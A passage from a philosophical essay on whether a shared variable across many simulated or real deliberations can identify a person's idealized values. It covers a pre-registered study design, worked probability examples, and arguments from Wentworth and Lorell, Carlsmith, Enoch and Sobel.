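One reply is that idealized people could watch for such failures themselves. Armstrong worries that they might notice only after they had altered their own values. He would use their judgment for technical problems but try to settle the basic questions about values beforehand.

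A trend towards agreement would help, but it would be hard to extrapolate. Suppose pairs of similar groups reach different verdicts 20% of the time after one week and 14% after four. Disagreement could be falling by 30% each time the length quadruples. It would then be about 1% after a thousand years, and one group's verdict would leave 0.09 bits of uncertainty about another's, if yes and no are equally common. But the same figures could also mean that disagreement is approaching a floor of 8%, halving its distance from that floor with each quadrupling, which would leave 0.40 bits of uncertainty after a thousand years.

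Under these two patterns, the disagreement rates after 16 weeks would be 9.8% and 11%. Telling the patterns apart with reasonable confidence would require roughly 2,500 pairs of groups, and even then an influence that appears only after decades could break the trend.

Extrapolating from observed deliberations would be more reasonable if groups with different tutors and early speakers kept moving closer together, and if a latent found after a weekend predicted the same people's verdicts six months later. It would also help if people's donations changed along with their stated views. Growing agreement within groups but not between them would count against extrapolating, as would frequent late reversals. No trend over time can show the effect of a change that none of the observed people underwent, such as a greatly enlarged memory.

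### A protocol fixed in advance

Suppose the researcher recruits 2,000 engineers and randomly divides them into 200 groups of ten. She varies the reading order and the tutor's opinion between groups and keeps the groups from contacting each other. She records each engineer's private verdict on the first day and again after a weekend, six weeks and six months.

Before the engineers start, she simulates each of them in three batches, using different simulators for each batch. The latent is the majority verdict in the first batch. Here is one reasonable set of thresholds for a yes/no question on which opinion is fairly evenly divided:

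| Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Information that any two simulated batches share | At least 0.5 bits |
| Redundancy error in simulation: uncertainty about the latent after seeing another batch's majority | At most 0.05 bits |
| Mediation error in simulation: information that the other two batches share, given the latent | At most 0.05 bits |
| Redundancy error with people: uncertainty about the latent after seeing a real six-month verdict | At most 0.5 bits |
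| Mediation error with people: what another simulated batch adds about the real verdict, given the latent | At most 0.05 bits |

With 2,000 engineers, the redundancy threshold in simulation allows about five mismatches between two batches at 95% confidence. The threshold with people is looser because each engineer gives only one noisy verdict. It is a match rate of 89%, slightly below the 92% ceiling that the retest study suggests. Current digital twins would fail badly because their answers correlate with people's at only about 0.20.

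The latent should also reduce uncertainty about the six-month verdict by at least 0.1 bits once the engineer's first-day verdict, age, income and politics are known. A latent from a similar engineer's profile should do clearly worse. The researcher also needs two control groups, one that only answers the surveys and one that spends the same time on unrelated reading, and a simulated version of each.

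Any of these results would refute the claim that the latent captures what the engineers' deliberations share:

- The 95% confidence interval for any of the four errors lies entirely above its threshold. (If the interval includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive.)
- The latent fails to beat the first-day verdict, or a similar engineer's profile works just as well.
- After six months, groups with opposing tutors differ by more than 10 percentage points in how many members say yes.
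- Groups disagree with one another as often after six months as they did after a weekend.
- Real groups disagree much more often than simulated groups that follow the same procedure.

She should calculate the confidence intervals by group, since ten people who argue together don't provide ten independent outcomes. If more than 95% of engineers reach the same verdict, she should report that separately, because the outcomes would vary too little for these thresholds to apply. If the latent fails, she can revise it, but she will need to test the revision on new engineers.

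## Whether the variable found would be the person's idealized value

Suppose that protocol goes well, so that the latent predicts what the engineers conclude after six months, groups with opposing tutors end up close together, and Dana's value of the latent is "yes, at least 10%". It still doesn't follow that giving 10% is what Dana values on reflection. Deliberations can reach the same conclusion for reasons that have little to do with anyone's values. And even if the agreement comes from Dana's values, she can ask why she should defer to it.

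### Other reasons why deliberations agree

The runs may agree because they share a fact about the world. Carlsmith's Alfred, whose puppy is a robot, would stop caring about its happiness in every run that told him the truth, but he may have wanted all along for conscious creatures to be happy. Suppose Dana's runs end in yes exactly when the evidence shows that charities save lives cheaply, and an observer thinks the evidence is equally likely to go either way. Her verdict is then a perfect natural latent with 1 bit of entropy. But once the observer knows what the evidence shows, the runs share no further information, so the whole bit was about charities. To test for this, a researcher can ask for verdicts on stipulated cases, such as "if $5,000 saved a life" and "if $500,000 did". Dana's pattern of answers is a better candidate for her value than the original verdict.

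Agreement can also be merely verbal. In an Alignment Forum discussion of whether human values converge, one participant imagined a pizza lover and a seafood lover who disagree about dishes but both want tasty food, and suggested that at a high enough level of abstraction everyone might want the same thing, such as human flourishing. A critic replied that people have to act in the concrete world. If we describe the world using only the states "good" and "bad", everyone prefers good, but they may disagree completely about which situations are good. Dana's runs could all end with "I should give my fair share", meaning 1% in one run and 20% in another. Asking for amounts and for decisions in particular cases would reveal the disagreement.

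People with different aims often need the same rules, too. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines one society that values paperclips and another that values staples. Both would probably forbid theft, because theft disrupts production. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, judge that present moral agreement is largely instrumental, meaning that people agree because the same rules serve their different aims. A case in which the rule no longer serves one of the aims can distinguish them. If some of Dana's runs favour giving because it saves lives and others because it makes people admire her, a question about anonymous donations should separate those runs.

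Pressure to conform is another problem, as with Carlsmith's Betty, who supports a cause partly to fit in with her peers. Keeping verdicts private and groups separate guards against pressure within a study, but not against pressure people felt before it. One reader of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a 2024 post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives the example of someone who moves to a new community and finds a few years later that she has mysteriously adopted its politics. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that if conformism explains why thoughtful people's moral views overlap, they shouldn't agree with societies they have never interacted with. This is a good test in principle, but very few societies are now isolated enough for it.

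The effect of the question's wording is easier to check. Asking whether Dana should give "at least 10%" suggests that 10% is a reasonable amount. The researcher can ask some engineers about 3% and others about 30%, and let the rest name a figure. If most engineers asked about 30% accept it, but those who choose their own figure rarely go above 5%, the wording produced the agreement.

A bias common to all human minds is the hardest case. Suppose every run favours one child whose photograph Dana has seen over ten children she knows only as a number. An experimenter can remove the photograph and show that the verdict changes, much as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did by changing the order of cases, but this doesn't show which verdict is mistaken. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Denny plans to buy a grand piano with $10,000 that could save several lives, but would donate the money if he imagined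 those lives more vividly. Vividness seems to improve Denny's judgment, yet it seems to distort Dana's. Carlsmith asks what could count as an evaluative bias if there is no independent truth about value. The researcher can tell people about the effect and ask whether they stand by their verdicts, but the same bias could affect their answers. If everyone has the bias and endorses it, no study of human deliberation will show that it is a bias.

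### What people care about, and how much

A natural abstraction is a high-level concept, such as "tree" or "temperature", that very different observers would form from the same environment. Wentworth believes that the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions, and has put the probability at 85% or more. Wentworth has been agnostic about whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction, and regards the differences between distant cultures as the main argument against it.

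Dana might care about a child's life, her parents' company and a secure retirement. An observer from another culture could understand all three and still not know how much of one she would give up for another. A latent over her runs could easily capture only these concepts and not the trade-offs between them. Suppose each run ends with an essay that describes what is at stake in one of eight ways (lives saved, years of good health and so on) and then recommends giving either 5% or 20%. An observer considers the eight descriptions equally likely beforehand. If the description is the same in every run but the figure varies at random, the description is a perfect natural latent with 3 bits of entropy. It passes both conditions but contains no information about how much Dana should give. The researcher should therefore analyse trade-offs separately from the terms in which people describe them.

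The claim about values could mean two things. It could mean that many kinds of mind would come to *have* values like ours, just as many civilizations would think of a sphere. Or it could mean that anyone who studied humans would need a concept of what humans value, just as aliens who visited us would need a concept of the human shape, though they would never have thought of it on their own. A successful latent over Dana's runs supports only a modest version of the second claim, that her values are a useful concept for predicting her deliberations, perhaps as useful to a con artist as to a friend.

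### Reward as evidence about values

Wentworth and Lorell also give an account of what a person's values are in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They start from the experience of wanting something, trying it and finding it disappointing. People describe this as having been wrong about what they wanted, which suggests that they have beliefs about their values and can correct them. On this account, the evidence that corrects these beliefs is reward, the brain signal that makes experiences feel good or bad.

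In their example, a person eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys the taste, and concludes that they are good. Then someone tells her they are ant larvae, she feels disgusted, and she lowers her estimate. When she hears that they are healthy, she raises it again without any new reward, because she already believes she values health. Finally, she reflects that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. She would have felt the disgust whatever her values were, so it is weaker evidence about them, an inference statisticians call explaining away, and she partly reverses the downgrade.

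Verdicts from deliberation can work as evidence in a similar way, and because of explaining away, the variety of runs matters more than their number. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana values giving 10%, and an independent 50% chance that her tutor could talk anyone into it. A run ends in yes if either is true. One yes raises the probability that she values giving to 67%, but learning that the tutor is that persuasive would bring it back to 50%. A thousand more runs with the same tutor would leave it at 67%. Three runs with unrelated tutors, each with a 50% chance of being that persuasive, would raise it to 89% if all three ended in yes.

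But a verdict is a conclusion that Dana draws from many rewards, along with arguments and things other people have told her, and not itself a reward. Wentworth and Lorell count stated preferences as a useful proxy for values that sometimes breaks down, and a verdict is a stated preference, though an unusually careful one. A study of real deliberation could get closer to their evidence by recording both what Dana decided and when she felt unexpectedly uneasy or pleased. A deliberation that nobody carries out produces no rewards, and a language model simulating one produces only a guess about them.

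In the sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell explain in what sense values exist. They imagine a computer-generated video of an object that doesn't exist in the world. Viewers can still recognize the object from one moment to the next and discover a scratch on it, because a single object is the most compact explanation of all the images. Similarly, someone's values exist to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly explains her reward signals. They accept that this is an empirical claim and that human rewards might not fit it.

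This resembles the search for a natural latent, since both look for one thing behind many observations. But Wentworth and Lorell want to explain signals from Dana's actual life, whereas a latent over deliberations explains what several possible reflections have in common. Her rewards could be entirely consistent today, and she could still reach different conclusions in different runs of the deliberation, because reflection might change what she finds rewarding.

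Their account treats a lasting change in rewards, such as the one many people experience after having children, as a change in values. So if Dana gives generously for twenty years and comes to enjoy it, her values may have changed. If she instead notices that she has always felt uneasy about spending so much on herself, she has learned something about the values she already had. Both runs end in yes, so a latent over the verdicts can't be used to distinguish them, even though only the second reveals something about Dana's present values.

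It can also be unclear which signals to discount. Wentworth and Lorell say that someone who feels a drug rush will usually recognize that the drug is interfering with her rewards. One commenter replied that some drug users say the drug is wonderful, and that people may call a signal an intrusion because they don't like to think of themselves as pursuing it. Dana might dismiss her guilt as the tutor's doing in one run and accept it as her conscience in another.

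### Why Dana should defer to the result

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges subjectivists, who think a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her, to explain why the attitudes that count should be those she would have under better conditions. Sobel recounts Enoch's analogy with a watch. We replace a weak battery because we want the watch to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it noon, there would be no reason to replace the battery. In the same way, Enoch argues, improving Dana's reflection makes sense if there is already a truth about value for her to find, but subjectivists deny that there is. Idealization then looks like an ad hoc way to avoid the implausible answers they would get from her actual desires, since people often want things that would make them miserable.

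Wentworth and Lorell's account could give idealization the purpose Enoch asks for. If there is already a fact about which valuation best explains Dana's rewards, reflection can help her find it. But then the deliberations would only be evidence of her values. They could all be wrong, in which case even a perfect natural latent over them would be wrong too. Idealizing subjectivism makes the stronger claim that things are valuable to her *because* she would endorse them.

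Sobel defends that stronger claim by comparing idealization to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. These precautions ensure that she reacts to what the ice cream is really like, without assuming that there is a correct favourite independent of her reactions. A desire based on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, not really for that object, so subjectivists have their own reason to prefer informed desires.

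This is a good reason for some parts of Dana's procedure. Showing her accurately what a generous life would be like corresponds to letting her taste the ice cream, and varying the reading order to varying the order of flavours. But it is no reason to take a vote among a hundred copies of her, or to prefer the majority verdict when every run gave an equally accurate picture. Sobel also limits the argument to what is good for a person, though he thinks it extends to reasons for action. Dana is asking what she ought to do for strangers, which is a very different question from which ice cream is better for her.

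Other defenders appeal to ordinary practice, in which people who are unsure what to want try to imagine the options more fully. Enoch replies that they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. But the practice may assume only that people can be mistaken. Similarly, someone who thinks that being red is just a matter of looking red to people can still insist on good light for judging colors. The philosopher Dale Dorsey goes further, arguing that subjectivism itself requires idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't refute subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary concept of value. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his reply to Sobel, maintains his objection to idealizing.

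Sobel's reply seems to justify correcting Dana's false beliefs, but idealization usually involves much more. Carlsmith points out that, of the eight examples he uses to motivate the view, only Alfred's is a straightforward mistake about how to get what he wants. Harriet, for instance, wants her co-worker to suffer and also wishes she didn't want that. Both are desires, and more information wouldn't determine which should take priority.

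Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose Dana, who thinks of herself as an altruist, learns that it would make her one too. If every run includes the novel, every run ends with her giving nothing. An observer who didn't know beforehand which way the novel pushes people would find a perfect natural latent, and it would reflect genuine agreement among the deliberations. Dana could still reasonably regard the novel as brainwashing.

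Asking the reflective Danas whether they approve of the procedure doesn't help. The egoists would presumably be glad they had read the novel, just as a person brainwashed into maximizing paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing. As Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap." One of his readers suggests small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next, and Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to defer to this process. It would at least let today's Dana refuse the novel. But the reader expects it to become less useful after the first few steps, once she has fixed the obvious problems and has to choose between kinds of reflection.

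Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that any two natural latents *over the same variables* contain the same information. But runs with the novel have a different natural latent from runs without it, and the theorem gives no reason to choose either set of runs.

Uniqueness also doesn't fix the variable's direction. A variable that equals 1 when Dana's runs favour giving and 0 when they oppose it determines the variable with those numbers reversed, so mathematically they are the same latent. Someone who wanted to frustrate her considered wishes would need the same information as someone who wanted to fulfil them. Any reason Dana has to follow the verdict rather than defy it must come from outside the mathematics.

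Carlsmith concludes that the reason has to come partly from Dana. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, even if every idealization procedure led to it. On this view, the latent is like advice. Dana might have excellent reasons to trust it, particularly if she approved of the procedure in advance, but whether to trust it is still her choice.

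### How different views of ethics would read the result

| Who is reading it | If Dana's runs share a verdict | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes | The verdict may be true, if reflection tends to find moral truths | Some of the runs ended in error |
| A subjectivist | The verdict is what she values, if the procedure has authority for her | What she values is partly indeterminate |
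| Someone who expects several stable end points | This procedure leads her to one of them | The next task is to find out what the end points are |

Realists disagree about how much a failure to converge would matter. In a comment on his essay, Carlsmith distinguishes realists who think idealized people always recognize what is valuable from those who think they might not. Persistent disagreement among well-designed runs would be a serious problem for the first group, but the second could easily accept it. Both groups would want many people to agree under many procedures, because a verdict shared only by Dana's runs could just be a fact about Dana.

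Even agreement across humanity would be weak evidence for realism, since people's shared evolved psychology could also produce it. Suppose someone considers realism and subjectivism equally likely, and expects convergence with 80% probability if realism is true and 60% if subjectivism is. Finding convergence would raise her confidence in realism only to 57%, while finding none would lower it to 33%.

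For a subjectivist, deliberations can converge without anyone having found a truth that binds everyone. In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, Carlsmith imagines Clippy, an AI system that would still want to maximize paperclips after exhaustive reflection with full knowledge of the non-moral facts. An observer unsure what Clippy wanted could find an excellent natural latent over its deliberations. On the subjectivist view, that latent would have the same standing for Clippy as Dana's has for Dana, and neither latent would give the other agent a reason to change.

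The debate on the Effective Altruism Forum is about how far such agreement would extend. The post with the paperclip and staple societies gives about a 75% chance that a non-negligible fraction of possible minds, including humans, would approximately agree after reflection. If our moral views turn out to go deeper than their evolutionary origins, it gives a 40% chance that each person would end up with significantly different values, 15% that many humans would converge on something peculiar to humans, and 45% that they would converge on something that some aliens would also reach. The post describes these numbers as very uncertain. A study of engineers might provide evidence against the first of these three possibilities, but it couldn't distinguish the other two, because all its participants are human.

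Moorhouse and MacAskill are more pessimistic. They think it unlikely that most people would converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. They argue that past moral progress is weak evidence for such convergence because it may have been luck. They put more hope in partial convergence, combined with trade and compromise among people who still disagree.

If they are right, the differences between runs may be more useful than the latent. People can't negotiate a good compromise without knowing what each side wants and how strongly, and a natural latent leaves that information out when the sides don't share it. A negative result would then be a reason to map the end points of the deliberations and how often each occurs.

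It could also leave Dana with some guidance. Carlsmith expects his possible idealized selves to disagree about a great deal, but he expects hardly any of them to want to spend their resources on eating bricks. If Dana's runs ended anywhere between 5% and 20%, with no natural latent behind the exact figures, every run would still support giving more than the 1% she gives now.
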